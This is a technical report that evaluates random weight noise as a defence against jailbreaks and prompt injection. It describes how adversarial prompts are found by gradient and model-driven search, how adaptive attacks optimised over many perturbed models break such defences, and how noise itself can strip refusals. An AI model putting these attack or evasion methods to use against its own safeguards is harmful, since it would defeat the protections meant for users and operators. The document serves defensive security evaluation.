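# Random weight noise as a defence against adversarial prompts, and attacks optimised against many perturbed models

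## What the defence is and what is needed to judge it

A prompt tuned to make one language model misbehave often stops working when someone slightly changes the numbers inside the model. In the proposed defence, the model's operator adds random noise to those numbers before the model answers, so that the prompt runs on a slightly different model from the one the attacker tuned it on. The objection is that an attacker who knows about the noise can tune a prompt against many noisy copies at once.

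*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suggests both the defence and the stronger attack in two adjacent sentences. It calls the defence naive and tests neither idea. The paper is mostly about how further training erodes a model's safety. The defence came from a side observation that known attack prompts succeeded less often on slightly changed copies of two open models. For one of those models, the observation is based on four working prompts.

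### Weights, refusals and prompts found by search

A language model takes a text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it computes those probabilities from the text. Developers set the weights by training. They define a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what they want, and compute its gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Then they change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

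A model trained on text from the internet can produce a lot of output that its developers don't want. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual remedy, which is to train the model further on example answers written by people, then towards the answers that people prefer when they compare several. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It reduces harmful output, but NIST notes that attackers can try to recover the model's underlying ability to produce it.

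Inputs that do this are called adversarial prompts. The attack is called a jailbreak when the user is trying to get round the model's restrictions, and a prompt injection when a third party plants instructions in, say, a web page that the model will read on someone else's behalf. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction.

Some adversarial prompts are written by hand, and many others are found by a computer search that resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the text changes. The attacker chooses an answer that the model should refuse, defines a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin that answer, and keeps the changes to the prompt that lower the loss. An attacker who has the weights can use the gradient to pick promising changes, while an attacker without them can use trial and error or have another language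 model propose rewordings. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they could the brightness of a pixel, and Nasr and colleagues still regard gradient-based attacks on language models as unreliable.

A prompt found by search can overfit, fitting its target closely but little else. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents devised new attack algorithms, gives an example from a language model used as a safety filter. The best existing method, tuned on a single harmful request, reduced the loss to 0.02. On 40 other requests, the loss was 0.91 and the attack succeeded 48% of the time. Weight noise changes the model's weights rather than the request, but the hope is similarly that the attacker has overfitted.

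### Notation

Write θ for the original weights, δ for the noise and x for the prompt. The attacker's loss on the perturbed model is then L(θ + δ, x). If y is the answer the attacker is after (in practice usually just its opening words), the common choice is

L(θ + δ, x) = −log p(y | x; θ + δ),

where p is the probability that the model with weights θ + δ continues x with y. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A low loss is good for the attacker.

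Each draw of δ gives one perturbed model, and the models that the noise can plausibly produce make up the neighbourhood of θ. The simplest noise adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to every weight. Peng and colleagues instead took a random direction and scaled it to the size of each layer, with one multiplier α for the whole model. At α = 0.1, the change to every layer is a tenth as large as the layer.

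Let s(x) be the share of draws on which prompt x succeeds. The defence was inspired by the observation that s(x₀) is low for a prompt x₀ tuned on θ alone. But the defence needs s(x) to be low for every prompt an attacker could find, and the observation is very little evidence of that. An attacker could search directly for a high s(x), for instance by minimising the average of L(θ + δ, x) over many draws (the averaged-loss attack, or EOT).

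The defence must also keep s low for plain harmful requests, which use no trickery. Peng and colleagues found that refusals of such requests hold up under small random changes to the weights, within what they call a safety basin. But *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that weight noise consistently raised the attack success rate in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The noise therefore has to be large enough to disrupt a tuned prompt and small enough to preserve the refusals, and whether such a size exists has to be measured for each model.

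### Training noise, prompt noise and random output

The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences into those that alter the prompt, those that inspect the output and those that retrain the model. Adding noise to the weights at inference fits none of these well, because it alters the model without training it. That may be one reason it is easily confused with similar-sounding techniques.

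The oldest use of random weight perturbation is as an aid to training. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) looks for weights θ that minimise the average of L(θ + δ) over Gaussian noise, where L is now the ordinary loss on training data, so that the model does better on data it has not seen. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the paper's best variant raised an image classifier's accuracy to 78.04%, from 76.77% under plain random perturbation. The noise is gone once training ends, which leaves one fixed set of weights for an attacker to study. The formula is almost the same as that of the averaged-loss attack, except that the attacker adjusts x instead of θ.

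Some training aims at safety under noise. *Aligned but Fragile* adds a second training stage so that refusals better withstand later disturbances, and *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) scores how sturdy a model's refusals are by the width and depth of its safety basin. Neither is a noise defence, though a sturdier model could presumably tolerate a larger δ at use. But if a model behaves much the same at all nearby weights, an adversarial prompt may also carry over more easily to its perturbed copies.

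Prompt noise changes the prompt instead of the weights. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of the incoming prompt, changes random characters in each, collects the answers and returns one that agrees with the majority. On the open models Vicuna and Llama 2, the character changes alone at least halved the success rate of prompts found by search at nearly every noise level. Anyone who can query a model can use this type of defence, whereas weight noise requires control of the model. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), a recent descendant of *SmoothLLM* with a theoretical guarantee, therefore works on closed models.

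Researchers have also added noise to the numbers a model computes while answering a prompt, with opposite results. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) adds it to the embeddings, the first numerical form of the prompt, to detect jailbreaks, and reports lower attack success than existing defences. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) adds it to the activations, deeper in the model. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, the average jailbreak success rate over 12 trials rose from 2% without noise to 32% at σ = 0.0075. This result does not show what noise at the same σ would do in the weights, where it would disturb the model differently.

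Most chatbots already behave randomly because they sample each token according to its probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how often they stray from the most likely one. Weight noise changes the probabilities themselves. The two look alike from the outside because either can make a prompt succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a careless experimenter will attribute failures to weight noise that actually come from sampling. Peng and colleagues avoided this by having the model always take its most likely token.

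The measurement is often random too, because researchers commonly use a second model, the judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful. When *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, measured attack success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in every configuration. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so the judge's randomness had caused all of it. Changing the target model's temperature moved success by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. To isolate the effect of weight noise, an experiment therefore needs to hold the sampling and the judge fixed and vary only δ.

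Randomness of any sort, if redrawn for every query, also gives an attacker a new chance with each retry. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that, for one set of 160 prompts, raising the temperature barely changed success on a single try but left fewer prompts with no chance of success, so an attacker who could keep the best of many samples did very well. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) makes the same criticism of randomised defences in general.

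### What the attacker knows

Whether the defence works depends on what one supposes the attacker to have. Four cases are enough.

| The attacker has | What the attacker can do | Should the defence hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Try prompts and retry them, or tune them on a surrogate model and hope for transfer | Yes |
| θ, without knowing of the noise | Minimise L(θ, x) | Yes, but this proves little |
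| θ and the distribution of δ | Make perturbed models at home and tune x on many of them | Yes; this is the real test |
| θ and the exact δ in use | Minimise L(θ + δ, x) directly | No |

The standard terms for what an attacker knows are coarser. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, black-box attackers, who know little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and gray-box attackers, who fall in between. For a randomised defence, "everything" could include the random values or only their distribution, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences against adversarial inputs, asks defenders to state which. The defence considered here depends on the attacker not knowing δ, because to someone who knows it the perturbed model is just another fixed model, and nothing in the proposal makes θ + δ harder to attack than θ.

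The defence's only secret is therefore the noise draw. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) requires that a legitimate secret be easy for the defender to replace and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness with a publicly known distribution meets both requirements. A single random vector added to every output fails, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A weight draw that the operator keeps for months falls between these cases, because it is easy to replace but every answer reveals a little about which prompts work on it.

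An evaluation should assume that the attacker knows the method itself. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the design (Kerckhoffs' principle), and Carlini and colleagues apply this even to attackers who see only the model's answers. They call a defence's success against an attacker unaware of it a "bare-minimum". The assumption is reasonable for weight noise, because the idea has been in print since 2024 and there are few natural noise distributions.

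Language-model defences have also done badly against attacks adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had first reported attack success near zero. Success rose above 90% for most of them. Against two defences, one that marks trusted text with special delimiters and one that repeats the user's prompt after the untrusted text, success rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95% with adapted ones. This base rate is not specific to weight noise, but it is bad enough that testing a new defence only on old prompts gives no reason to think it is an exception.

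The extra computation the adapted attack needs doesn't help the defence much either. Averaging over 20 draws takes about 20 times as much computation per step as attacking θ alone. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that robustness has not increased if finding an adversarial input takes ten seconds instead of one, and Nasr and colleagues would not count a few days of GPU time as security. Adapting an attack is also taking less human work. The agents in *Claudini* started from a library of more than 30 known methods and produced one that succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier automated method had succeeded 82% of the time.

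The defence is useless against jailbreaks of a freely downloadable model, because an attacker who holds θ can run the model without noise or train the refusals away. It has a purpose where the operator runs the model and the attacker wants something from that running system. Prompt injection is the clearest case, because the target is another person's assistant, with access to that person's files and accounts. Closed models are another case, because although their weights are secret, prompts tuned on open models sometimes transfer to them, and NIST lists this as a feasible attack. Testing against an attacker who has θ then gives a worst-case figure, which an operator should want before relying on the noise.

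### What an evaluator has to find out

1. Do prompts that work on θ stop working on θ + δ, and on how many prompts and models has anyone shown it?
2. How much noise does that take, in which parts of the model, and what does it cost in ordinary usefulness and in refusals of plain harmful requests?
3. Can an attacker find a single prompt that works across most of the neighbourhood, and how many draws does the search need?
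4. What happened to weight-noise defences for image classifiers when somebody attacked them in this way?
5. Does the answer carry over to a language model, where the search is harder?
6. Should the operator redraw δ for every query, keep one draw secret, or take a vote over several?
7. Can anyone prove an upper limit on s(x), or is the best available statement that the attacks tried so far have failed?

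## Measuring whether adversarial prompts survive a change of weights

Whether the defence works depends on s(x), the share of noise draws on which an adversarial prompt x still succeeds. In their main experiment, Peng and colleagues randomly changed the weights of several open models and counted how many plain harmful requests each changed model answered. They tested adversarial prompts the same way only near the end of the paper.

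### The procedure

The test starts from the original weights θ and draws a Gaussian random number for every weight, which gives a random direction d. It then rescales the direction one layer at a time:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

Here θᵢ stands for the weights of layer i, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. After rescaling, the direction is exactly as long in each layer as the layer's own weights. The quantity plotted is

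f(α) = S(θ + α d̂),

where S is the attack success rate and α sets the amount of noise. The rescaling matters because layers differ in scale, and noise of one fixed size could swamp one layer and barely touch another.

Peng and colleagues varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. They used the same random direction at every step, and a negative α subtracts it from the weights. At each step they gave the perturbed model 80 of the 520 plain harmful requests in AdvBench, and counted an answer as a success for the attacker unless it contained a phrase from a list of stock refusals.

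### Plain harmful requests

The experiment covered Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which is built on Llama 2. Without perturbation, all four refused nearly all 520 requests in the full set, with attack success rates from 0.19% for Llama 2 to 2.5% for Vicuna. The rate stays about that low while the perturbation scale α is small, then rises almost as abruptly as a step. The flat region and the steep rises around it form the safety basin.

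In sample answers, Llama 2 refused to write a tutorial on creating and distributing computer viruses at α = 0.25, began a fluent one at α = −0.25, and produced gibberish at ±0.5. So the basin need not be symmetrical, and some noise leaves the model fluent but stops it from refusing. An operator who added such noise as a defence could make the model answer harmful requests without any adversarial prompt.

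Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so the scoring counts it as a successful attack, which exaggerates the danger at the far ends. But the scoring doesn't create the basin. Peng and colleagues found a similar shape when they instead used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and again with a second set of requests.

They also reduce each plot to one number, the average of 100 minus the attack success rate over the whole range of α, leaving out any points where every attack succeeds. Llama 2 7B scores 85.32. Because those points are excluded, the number measures the basin's depth, but someone adding noise mostly needs to know its width. They compared widths only once, and found that Llama 2 13B had a wider basin than Llama 2 7B.

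Others have since found basins in newer models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a later Mistral model. They also found that basins grow with model size, and that the curve is still smooth in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. *HarmRLVR* (2025) shows a deep, wide basin around its starting model, with attack success of 2.5% at α = 0. Harmful training flattened that basin almost completely.

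The two main studies disagree about whether basins are unique to safety. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and saw accuracy drift gradually and at different rates, with no basin. Chen and colleagues found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as safety. The small number of subjects Peng and colleagues tested may partly explain the disagreement. In the newer Mistral model, the safety basin was much smaller than the one for general knowledge, so noise would damage refusals first.

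Such a plot may be misleading because one random direction may not resemble the others, so Chen and colleagues also tested many directions on Qwen2.5 7B. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions leave its safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01. If 10% of directions changed the score, 44 random directions would all leave it unchanged less than 1% of the time (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097). An evaluator could apply the same reasoning to an adversarial prompt. If the prompt failed on all of 44 independent draws, the evaluator could conclude with 99% confidence that its s(x) is below 10%.

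### Adversarial prompts

For the second test, Peng and colleagues took their prompts from a public archive of jailbreaks that had worked on named models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced the archive so that researchers could compare attacks and defences. The prompts came from two attack methods, GCG and PAIR. GCG uses the model's gradient to choose which tokens to change in a string added to the request, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until the target complies.

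The archive held only six such prompts for Llama 2, probably because PAIR and GCG rarely succeeded against it. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports that PAIR succeeded on 4 of 100 harmful requests against Llama 2 and GCG on 2. When Peng and colleagues ran the six prompts on the unperturbed model, four worked, so the plot starts from an attack success rate of 66.67%. They don't explain why the other two failed. A small difference in set-up may have broken them, which would suggest that these prompts are fragile.

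They moved the model's weights along the random direction and found perturbed models on which the prompts were much less effective. They concluded that some of these models are significantly safer than the original.

Peng and colleagues report the same sensitivity for Vicuna. The sample was probably much larger here, since the PAIR paper lists 88 successes for PAIR and 56 for GCG. But the effect looks smaller. The vertical axis of the Vicuna plot in their slides starts at 30%, so the attack success rate presumably never fell far below that on any perturbed model. Giving Vicuna the system prompt (standing instructions) written for Llama 2 made it safer across the whole region of perturbed weights.

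The Vicuna test also has a mismatch, because the archive's prompts target the 13-billion-parameter model and Peng and colleagues ran them on the 7-billion-parameter one. The prompts had already transferred to a different model before anyone added noise, so the plot doesn't show what happens to a prompt tuned on θ itself.

### How much six prompts can show

Suppose the six Llama 2 prompts were a random sample of all the prompts that these methods could produce. The usual exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the true success rate p then runs from the p at which four or more successes would have a probability of 2.5% to the p at which four or fewer would:

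- lower end: 15p⁴(1−p)² + 6p⁵(1−p) + p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.22
- upper end: 1 − 6p⁵(1−p) − p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.96

The starting rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. If a perturbed model had resisted all six prompts, its interval would run from 0 to 46%, which overlaps the first.

Comparing the same prompts before and after the noise is fairer, but it still doesn't make the result statistically significant. In the best case for the defence, all four working prompts fail on the perturbed model and the other two still don't work. If noise were equally likely to break a prompt or to repair one, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, so no outcome on these four prompts could have reached the conventional 5% threshold.

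The claim that some perturbed models are safer is also weaker than the defence needs, which is that a randomly drawn model is safer on average. If the prompts failed completely on 5 of 20 perturbed models and kept their 66.67% success on the other 15, the claim would be true and average success would still be 50%. The safest of 20 models will usually look good partly through luck, and these 20 all lie on one line, so they are far from independent draws. The test needs more independent draws and more than four working prompts, because adding to one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other.

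Fragile prompts may not fully explain the dip. When Peng and colleagues removed Vicuna's system prompt, attack success on plain requests, which contained no adversarial text and had not been tuned to any model, also peaked at the original weights and fell nearby. Some of the fall in the adversarial test could have the same cause, at least for Vicuna.

Automatic scoring adds more doubt. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 answers. Matching refusal phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time and flagged 64.2% of harmless answers as jailbreaks, while the best judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed 90.7% of the time. On a different set of 100 answers, the PAIR paper found about 80% agreement and 23% false positives for phrase matching. Peng and colleagues also saw the opposite error, when a model without safety training repeated its system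 prompt and the phrase matcher counted that as a refusal. Noise changes how a model words its answers, so it can change a phrase-matching score without changing whether the answers are harmful. Peng and colleagues report their check with Llama Guard 2 only for plain requests.

Thousands of prompts and a perfect judge would not solve the last problem, because nobody had optimised these prompts against the noise. Chao and colleagues point out that prompts reused from an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. These six may be particularly easy for the noise to defeat, since both attack methods nearly always failed on Llama 2, and a small change in the weights can stop a prompt that barely works.

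Their results show how much the choice of prompts matters. *SmoothLLM* reduced GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 80% to 4%, but it reduced the success rate of an attack that combines a handmade template with random search only from 89% to 68%. The template attack also succeeded on 90 of 100 requests against undefended Llama 2 7B, so anyone repeating the weight-noise test on that model could start with about 90 working prompts instead of four.

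### Sensitivity as a way of detecting attacks

An operator could also use the sensitivity without hoping that noise will break the attack, by running an input on many perturbed models and treating it as suspicious if the answer keeps changing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, did this with image classifiers. They made a set F of slightly altered copies of a network f, keeping only those with at least 90% of the original's accuracy, and measured the label change rate of an image x:

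ς(x) = (number of networks fᵢ in F with fᵢ(x) ≠ f(x)) / (number of networks in F)

One of their four ways of altering a network is close to weight noise. It replaces a small share of the weights with draws from a Gaussian that has the layer's own mean and standard deviation. With 1% of the weights replaced in a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), normal images changed label on 0.57% of the altered networks. The rate was 47.87% for images made by FGSM, a simple one-step attack, and 14.27% for images made by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that fools the classifier.

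To decide whether a new image is adversarial, the detector tests it on altered networks one at a time. After each network, it calculates how probable the label changes so far would be if the true rate of change were 10% below a threshold, and if it were 10% above. It stops when the changes are 19 times as probable under one rate as under the other. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the top of the range they had estimated for the average normal image. With the Gaussian method, the detector caught 94.9% of adversarial digits after an average of 75.5 networks. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it caught 85.5% after an average of 121.7. It also wrongly flagged 9.2% of normal digits and 20.7% of normal photographs. If one digit in a thousand were adversarial, the detector would raise nearly a hundred false alarms for every attack it caught.

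These figures are less encouraging for defence than for detection. Digits made adversarial with the Carlini–Wagner attack change label on 14% of altered networks, which is enough for a detector because it is 25 times the rate for normal images. But if an operator relied on one randomly altered network to break the attack, the digit would keep its wrong label about six times in seven.

Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial images are sensitive because most attacks stop just past the boundary between two labels, and small changes to the network move that boundary. Ordinary images that the network misclassifies are also sensitive, which is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, an attacker might evade the detector by pushing the image further past the boundary, but they did not test such an attack.

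### Later work on language models

The original adversarial-prompt test used two 7-billion-parameter language models that are now old. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on a newer model, or a version of the detector that adds random noise to a language model's weights. The closest later experiments either add noise to something other than the weights or change the weights in some way other than adding random noise.

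Researchers have perturbed embeddings to detect jailbreaks. The survey *JailbreakZoo* (2024) describes Gradient Cuff, which relies on the finding that a model's willingness to answer changes faster for jailbreaks than for normal prompts when the embeddings are perturbed. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* compared noise in the prompt text, the embeddings and the middle layers, and found that noise in the embeddings worked best. Embedding noise can also be written as weight noise. If W is the embedding matrix and E is noise added to it, a token x becomes (W + E)x = Wx + Ex, which is the usual embedding plus noise. Chen and colleagues use this equivalence to connect robustness to embedding noise with robustness to weight noise. The equivalence covers only the first layer, whereas the noise in the proposed defence affects every layer.

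Noise on the embeddings can also make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of harmful requests and drew new noise until the model complied. They got an unsafe answer to every request in JailbreakBench from every model they tried. A test of weight noise should therefore count the prompts that start working as well as those that stop.

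Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory, which changes every weight slightly but not randomly. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) ran prompts made for a full-precision model on its quantised copy. Prompts from PAIR and another automated method, AutoDAN, did significantly worse on the copy, while hand-written prompts did about as well as before. This result fits the idea that optimised prompts overfit, and implies that weight noise would do little against hand-written jailbreaks. An attacker can also target the rounding itself. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) formulates a search for a string that the full-precision model refuses and its 4-bit copy obeys.

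The largest test of this kind used further training. In *Locking it down*, a 2025 article from the security company Sophos, Vörös started with 300 GCG prompts for each of Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, all of which worked on the original model. Ordinary further training left roughly 40–60% of them working on Llama 2. Training designed to change the model's internal representation of refusal left 2.75% working on Llama 2 and 1.35% on Vicuna. So a change of weights that doesn't target refusals may leave about half the prompts working. The weight change alone may have disabled even fewer, because a tenth of the training examples came from AdvBench, which also supplied the test requests, and the extra practice at refusing could account for some of the drop. Vörös reports no attack optimised against the retrained models.

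Some adversarial prompts still work on a different model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG strings tuned on Qwen3-4B against Qwen3-32B, a model eight times the size. The success rate fell from 61.3% to 24.7% for strings tuned on a single task, but only from 47.5% to 36.0% for strings tuned to work across tasks. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time. A model with added noise is presumably much closer to its original than Qwen3-32B is to Qwen3-4B. Attackers may also be able to search for prompts that will survive a change of weights. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a model's internal states predict which prompts will still work after further training, and used those predictions to guide the search.

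## Choosing the noise and measuring what it costs

An operator who adds weight noise has to choose which layers to perturb, how much noise to add and what distribution to draw it from. The amount matters most, and it is the hardest choice to copy from published work because researchers state it in two different units.

### Two ways to set the scale

The simpler rule is to add noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight in the model. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) uses this rule to train language models by scoring many noisy copies on a task and moving the weights towards the copies that score well. Chen and colleagues use the same rule to map basins. Peng and colleagues instead make the noise in each layer a fixed fraction α of the layer's norm, ‖θᵢ‖.

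For a single layer whose weights average about zero and have standard deviation s, the two units are related by σ = αs. An m × n layer of this kind has a norm of s√(mn), so a 4096 × 4096 layer with s = 0.02 has a norm of 0.02 × 4096 ≈ 82. At α = 0.1 the noise has a norm of 8.2, which is a standard deviation of 0.002 per weight across the layer's 16.8 million weights.

The two rules give different results when layers differ in scale. With σ = 0.002 everywhere, the layer described above gets noise equal to 10% of its norm, but a layer with s = 0.005 gets 40% and a layer with s = 0.08 gets 2.5%. Peng and colleagues found that models broke down completely once the noise exceeded half the norm, so 40% could come close to ruining a layer. A noise setting relative to each layer's norm avoids this and is more likely to carry over to other models.

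Both groups perturbed all layers at once, so their results don't show where noise is most useful or most damaging. The model's structure gives some guidance. Noise in the last layer changes only the final probabilities, after the model has processed the whole prompt, so it probably acts much like a change in sampling. Noise in the embedding table shifts each token's embedding by the same amount wherever it appears. Noise in the middle layers changes how the model combines tokens, which is presumably what a tuned prompt exploits. An operator would have to test several placements.

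The shape of the noise distribution has a limited effect, because each output of a layer adds up thousands of noise terms, and such a sum is usually close to Gaussian even if the individual terms are not. The scale σ can also vary from draw to draw. RandOpt, a training method described in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026), picks σ for each draw at random from a small set and then scores the perturbed model on a few task examples. An operator could adapt the scoring step to discard draws that damage refusals. This would reduce the harm done by the noise, but it would not make the defence stronger against attacks, because an attacker could run the same check.

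### Weight noise compared with activation noise

The equation for embedding noise holds for any layer with weight matrix W, input x and noise E:

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex.

If each entry of E has standard deviation σ, each entry of Ex has standard deviation σ‖x‖, so the disturbance grows with the size of the input. For an input with 4096 entries of typical size 1, ‖x‖ = 64, and weight noise with σ = 0.002 shifts each output by about 0.13. If the input entries were ten times as large, the shift would be about 1.3. Activation noise adds a random number whose scale does not depend on x.

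The other difference is that one draw of E stays fixed for the whole prompt and answer. For two inputs x and x′, matching entries of Ex and Ex′ have covariance σ²(x·x′), so the same input always gets the same shift and similar inputs get similar shifts. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz drew new activation noise for every forward pass (one run through the model, which produces one token). Some of that noise may average out over a long answer. Weight noise can't average out this way, so a draw that weakens refusals does so for as long as the operator keeps it.

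Chen and colleagues trained small language models under weight noise and under activation noise, scaling the latter to each activation. They had expected similar results, but weight noise produced the wider basin, and they could not explain why.

### Giving each request its own draw

Weight noise is poorly suited to the way large services run their models. When a model generates text, it spends much of the time moving weights from memory to the processor. Operators therefore process requests in batches and use each weight for the whole batch once it has been loaded. The requests in a batch share one copy of the weights, so they also share the same random noise.

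Drawing noise once per batch adds little overhead. *DART-ES* (2026), another training method built on noisy copies, regenerates the noise from a stored random seed, adds it to the model one layer at a time and later subtracts it. This requires only enough extra memory to hold one layer's noise, and the model runs at its normal speed once the noise is in place. Operators who repeat this process should keep a clean copy of the weights, because rounding in low-precision arithmetic may prevent the subtraction from restoring them exactly.

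A full draw for every request takes far more compute and memory. As *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) points out, each draw requires generating or reading another mn numbers for every m × n matrix. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so storing 32 separate draws would take 448 GB.

Low-rank noise gets round most of this cost. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, build each noise matrix from two thin random ones, A with r columns of length m and B with r columns of length n:

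E = ABᵀ/√r, so that (W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r)A(Bᵀx).

The processor computes Wx for the whole batch as usual and then adds a small correction for each request. With r = 1, a 4096 × 4096 layer needs 8,192 random numbers per request instead of 16.8 million. Sarkar and colleagues gave every generation in a batch its own noise and reached up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batched inference. They were training models, and the language models they describe were recurrent networks, so a chatbot provider would have to measure the slowdown on its own system.

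*GRZO* (2026) describes an older method, Flipout, which keeps one full noise matrix for the batch and flips the signs of its rows and columns differently for each request. This requires a second full-sized multiplication in every layer, and the noise has the same magnitudes for every request in the batch.

| Method | Extra numbers for one 4096 × 4096 layer and 32 requests | Separate draw per request? |
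|---|---|---|
| One full draw, added to the weights | None once added | No |
| Full draw for each request | 537 million | Yes |
| Flipout | 16.8 million, plus 262,144 signs | Only the signs differ |
| Low-rank, r = 16 | 4.2 million | Yes |
| Low-rank, r = 1 | 262,144 | Yes |

Rank-one noise is less consistent than full noise, however. With full noise, the length of Ex is almost the same on every draw. With r = 1, it depends on a single random number, Bᵀx. On about 8% of draws, that number is less than a tenth of its standard deviation, and the noise barely changes the layer's output for that input. With r = 16, the length varies by only about 18%. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* reports that the leading difference between averages under low-rank and full noise is proportional to σ²/r. This difference is small when σ is small, but a defence needs noise large enough to break adversarial prompts. These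 methods all come from work on training, so an operator would have to test low-rank noise against attacks separately.

Providers often save computation by storing the intermediate results for a system prompt that many users share. Those results depend on the weights, so separate draws also require the model to process the system prompt again after each new draw. An operator who perturbed only the later layers could keep the stored results for the earlier ones.

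### How quickly refusals fail

Shahani and Scheutz measured closely how refusals fail as noise increases, though their noise was on the activations. They gave open models plain harmful requests and used Llama Guard 2 to label the answers. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B over 12 trials:

| σ | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 | 0.0065 | 0.007 | 0.0075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-output rate | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

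When σ rose by half, from 0.005 to 0.0075, the harmful-output rate rose sevenfold. If the rate rises as sharply at some level of weight noise, an operator has to stay well below that level, because a small error in the setting could cause a large increase in harmful outputs.

Most of the other models followed the same pattern to different degrees. The rate rose from 1% to 31% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Gemma 2B and from 2% to 16% for the much larger Gemma-2 27B. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, which went straight from coherent refusals to empty or incoherent output as the noise increased. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness made its refusals more robust, but one model is weak evidence for that.

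The most damaging noise ranged from σ = 0.00325 for Qwen2 7B to σ = 1.0 for Gemma-2 27B, a factor of about 300. Some of that range probably reflects differences in the size of the models' activations, since the experiment did not scale the noise to them. Without knowing that size, a reader can't tell whether a given σ is large or small.

These results can be consistent with the safety basin, because Shahani and Scheutz deliberately looked for noise levels at which the score had changed and the text was still readable. Their tables therefore mostly describe the edge of the stable region. The results for Llama 3.1 8B also include part of the stable region itself. Its harmful-output rate was 1% without noise, 1.8% at σ = 0.007 and 31% by σ = 0.0095. For noise on the weights themselves, *Aligned but Fragile* reported a consistent rise in attack success for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so in that model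 the stable region may be narrow, or attack success may rise slightly within it.

### What happens to ordinary ability

Shahani and Scheutz tested a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B on 15 competition mathematics problems, with five runs at each noise level. It solved 4 problems without noise, and an average of 3.8 at σ = 0.006, 1.8 at 0.007 and 0.8 at 0.008. These scores are less encouraging than their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning survives noise largely intact. At σ = 0.007 the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B still refused nearly every harmful request, so hard mathematics may fail before refusals do. The comparison is weak because the two models had different further training and the reasoning model left 10 of the 15 problems unfinished even without noise.

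Chen and colleagues provide the most useful figures for weight noise. Qwen2.5 7B's safety score stayed perfect up to σ = 0.001, and its scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed flat up to 0.0015. Its score on a set of programming problems fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at σ = 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

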